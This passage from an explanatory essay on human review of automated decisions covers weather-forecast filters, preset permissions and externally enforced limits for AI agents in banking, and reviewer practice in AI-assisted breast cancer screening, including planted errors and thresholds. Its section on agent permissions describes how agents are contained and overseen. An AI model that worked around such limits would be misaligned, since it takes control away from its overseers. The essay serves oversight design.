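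The company's temperature and rain forecasts scored better than in the year before. Rose and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a new automated forecasting system introduced in the same change, so the scores don't isolate the filters' effect. The design has lasted, and The Weather Company's *The human intelligence behind the forecast* describes more than 100 meteorologists who now work alongside the models.

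### Preset permissions for AI agents

Companies can set limits for AI agents in much the same way. Hsu and colleagues describe two banking arrangements that require fewer approvals than having a person approve every important action. In the first, an agent that monitors trading closes low-scoring alerts by itself and records its reasons, but passes on any alert that involves a restricted security or an unfamiliar pattern. This is selective review with an extra rule that sends some cases to a person however confident the agent is. In the second, a system accepts or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each one, so the bank sets rules beforehand and software blocks anything outside them.

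Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing such limits into a specification for the whole application, listing what the agents may do and when they must stop for a person. Separate software enforces the limits, so safety doesn't depend on the agents following them voluntarily. They built a prototype of the main parts, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions the limits would prevent in practice.

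Permissions and weather filters both let a person decide once instead of hundreds of times, which is attractive when users approve 93% of an agent's requests anyway. But a filter changes the forecast itself, while a permission usually controls only what kind of action an agent may take. An agent that may edit files in only one folder can't delete the company's database, but it can still write bad code in that folder. Hsu and colleagues make the same point about the limits that a bank's software platform imposes on all its agents. Those limits contain the agents but don't show that any agent's work is good, so someone still has to check it.

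Permissions can also go out of date. A weather filter expires after hours or days, whereas a permission may stay in force for months while the agent gets a new model, new tools or wider access to data. Hsu and colleagues would therefore give each approved set-up an end date and require new tests after important changes. Mistakes in a permission can also be harder to undo. The Weather Company's forecasters can see within minutes how a filter has changed one town's forecast and can easily replace a wrong temperature, but people may discover that a permission is too broad only after the agent has sent money.

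### Keeping the remaining review real

Reviewers who get only the doubtful cases can still approve them without looking. One remedy is to have them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This worked best in Green and Chen's experiments, and some screening programmes have tried versions of it. The Swedish trial's version was weak because the radiologists knew the risk score before they looked at the scan.

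*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a stricter design from the British study GEMINI. Two people read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan again with the AI's marks. In an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI also acted as an independent third reader, and the radiologists couldn't see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that three readers did better than the conventional arrangement.

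These studies select cases in which the person and the machine disagree, instead of selecting by the machine's confidence, so they can catch some confident mistakes. Suppose the person and the machine are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 18% of cases, and a second look at those could in principle catch every error except in the 1% of cases where both are wrong. If both are wrong in 5% of cases, they disagree in only 10%, and the second look misses the 5%. A person must still judge every case first, so this method improves accuracy without saving work.

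Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. A supervisor mixes cases with known mistakes into the reviewer's work, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes all the planted cases before they affect anyone. The supervisor also needs to include cases known to be correct, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

Ghanem also proposes comparing the planted errors with the machine's own, but describes only a protocol and reports no results from using it on human reviewers. The best evidence that workers can catch faulty outputs without being warned still comes from the accident with the child-welfare scores in Allegheny County.

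Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent the kind of decline that followed its introduction in Polish colonoscopy clinics. The Swedish trial happened to provide such practice. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the group without AI, so they worked unaided in about half their sessions. Radiologists at a hospital that used the AI for every scan would lose this practice and might come to rely on the scores more than those in the trial did. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow if people come to see the AI as safe. A hospital could keep some sessions free of AI, but it would need more readings and would probably find fewer cancers in those sessions.

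Limits on the number of cases per hour are easier to enforce. At 60 cases an hour, the 10,000 cases in the example would take 167 hours to review, while the 1,000 uncertain ones would take 17. Reviewing only the uncertain cases can therefore make a limit practical. A limit would stop reviewers from working as fast as Cigna's doctors did, but it can't ensure that they use the time well. The right limit also depends on the task. Some radiologists read a mammogram in 30 seconds, and the Swedish trial provides no evidence about whether they would find more cancers if they took a minute.

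### Reviewers who see only odd cases

Sending people only difficult cases changes what they get used to seeing, which may help at first. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* notes that radiologists who spend most of their time on normal images may become more likely to miss an abnormal one. In the worked example, a person who reviews every case encounters an error in about one case in 34, while a person who reviews only the uncertain cases encounters an error in one case in five and has more reason to keep looking.

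But people also learn what is abnormal by seeing many normal cases. A reviewer who sees only suspicious expense claims may forget how untidy honest ones can be, and start to reject them. A trainee who never sees ordinary claims may not learn to tell the difference. Mixing some high-confidence cases into the reviewer's work would help with both problems, and these could also serve as the random sample that shows whether the machine's confidence is justified.

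Selective review also treats people differently, since 9,000 of those in the example get a decision that no person has looked at. If these are loan decisions in the EU, they are still solely automated, and the lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Careful review of the doubtful applications may matter little to a borrower whom the machine confidently but wrongly refuses.

### Who sets the threshold

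Someone has to decide how confident the machine must be before it can act alone, and that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The 3.2% threshold in the example counts all errors equally. If the machine's errors do ten times as much harm as the reviewer's, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, and a person should review the 9,000 "confident" cases as well. A patient might well choose the lower threshold, while a hospital short of radiologists might choose the higher one.

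Managers may choose a threshold that sends reviewers as many cases as they can handle, but the level of risk then depends on the staffing budget. If half the reviewers leave and the manager raises the threshold to match, the machine starts to decide doubtful cases that would have gone to a reviewer the month before.

A threshold can also select different scans than intended, even if nobody changes it. The Swedish software was supposed to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of scans but gave it to only 7%, so two radiologists read fewer women's scans than planned. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one AI model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The newer version was better,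 but a clinic that installed it and kept the same threshold would have changed which women got a second reader.

Moving to a new hospital can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers tested Google's mammography system on past scans from five British screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The researchers found that the data at those sites differed enough from the earlier scans that the threshold needed resetting, and they learned this before any patient's result depended on the system.
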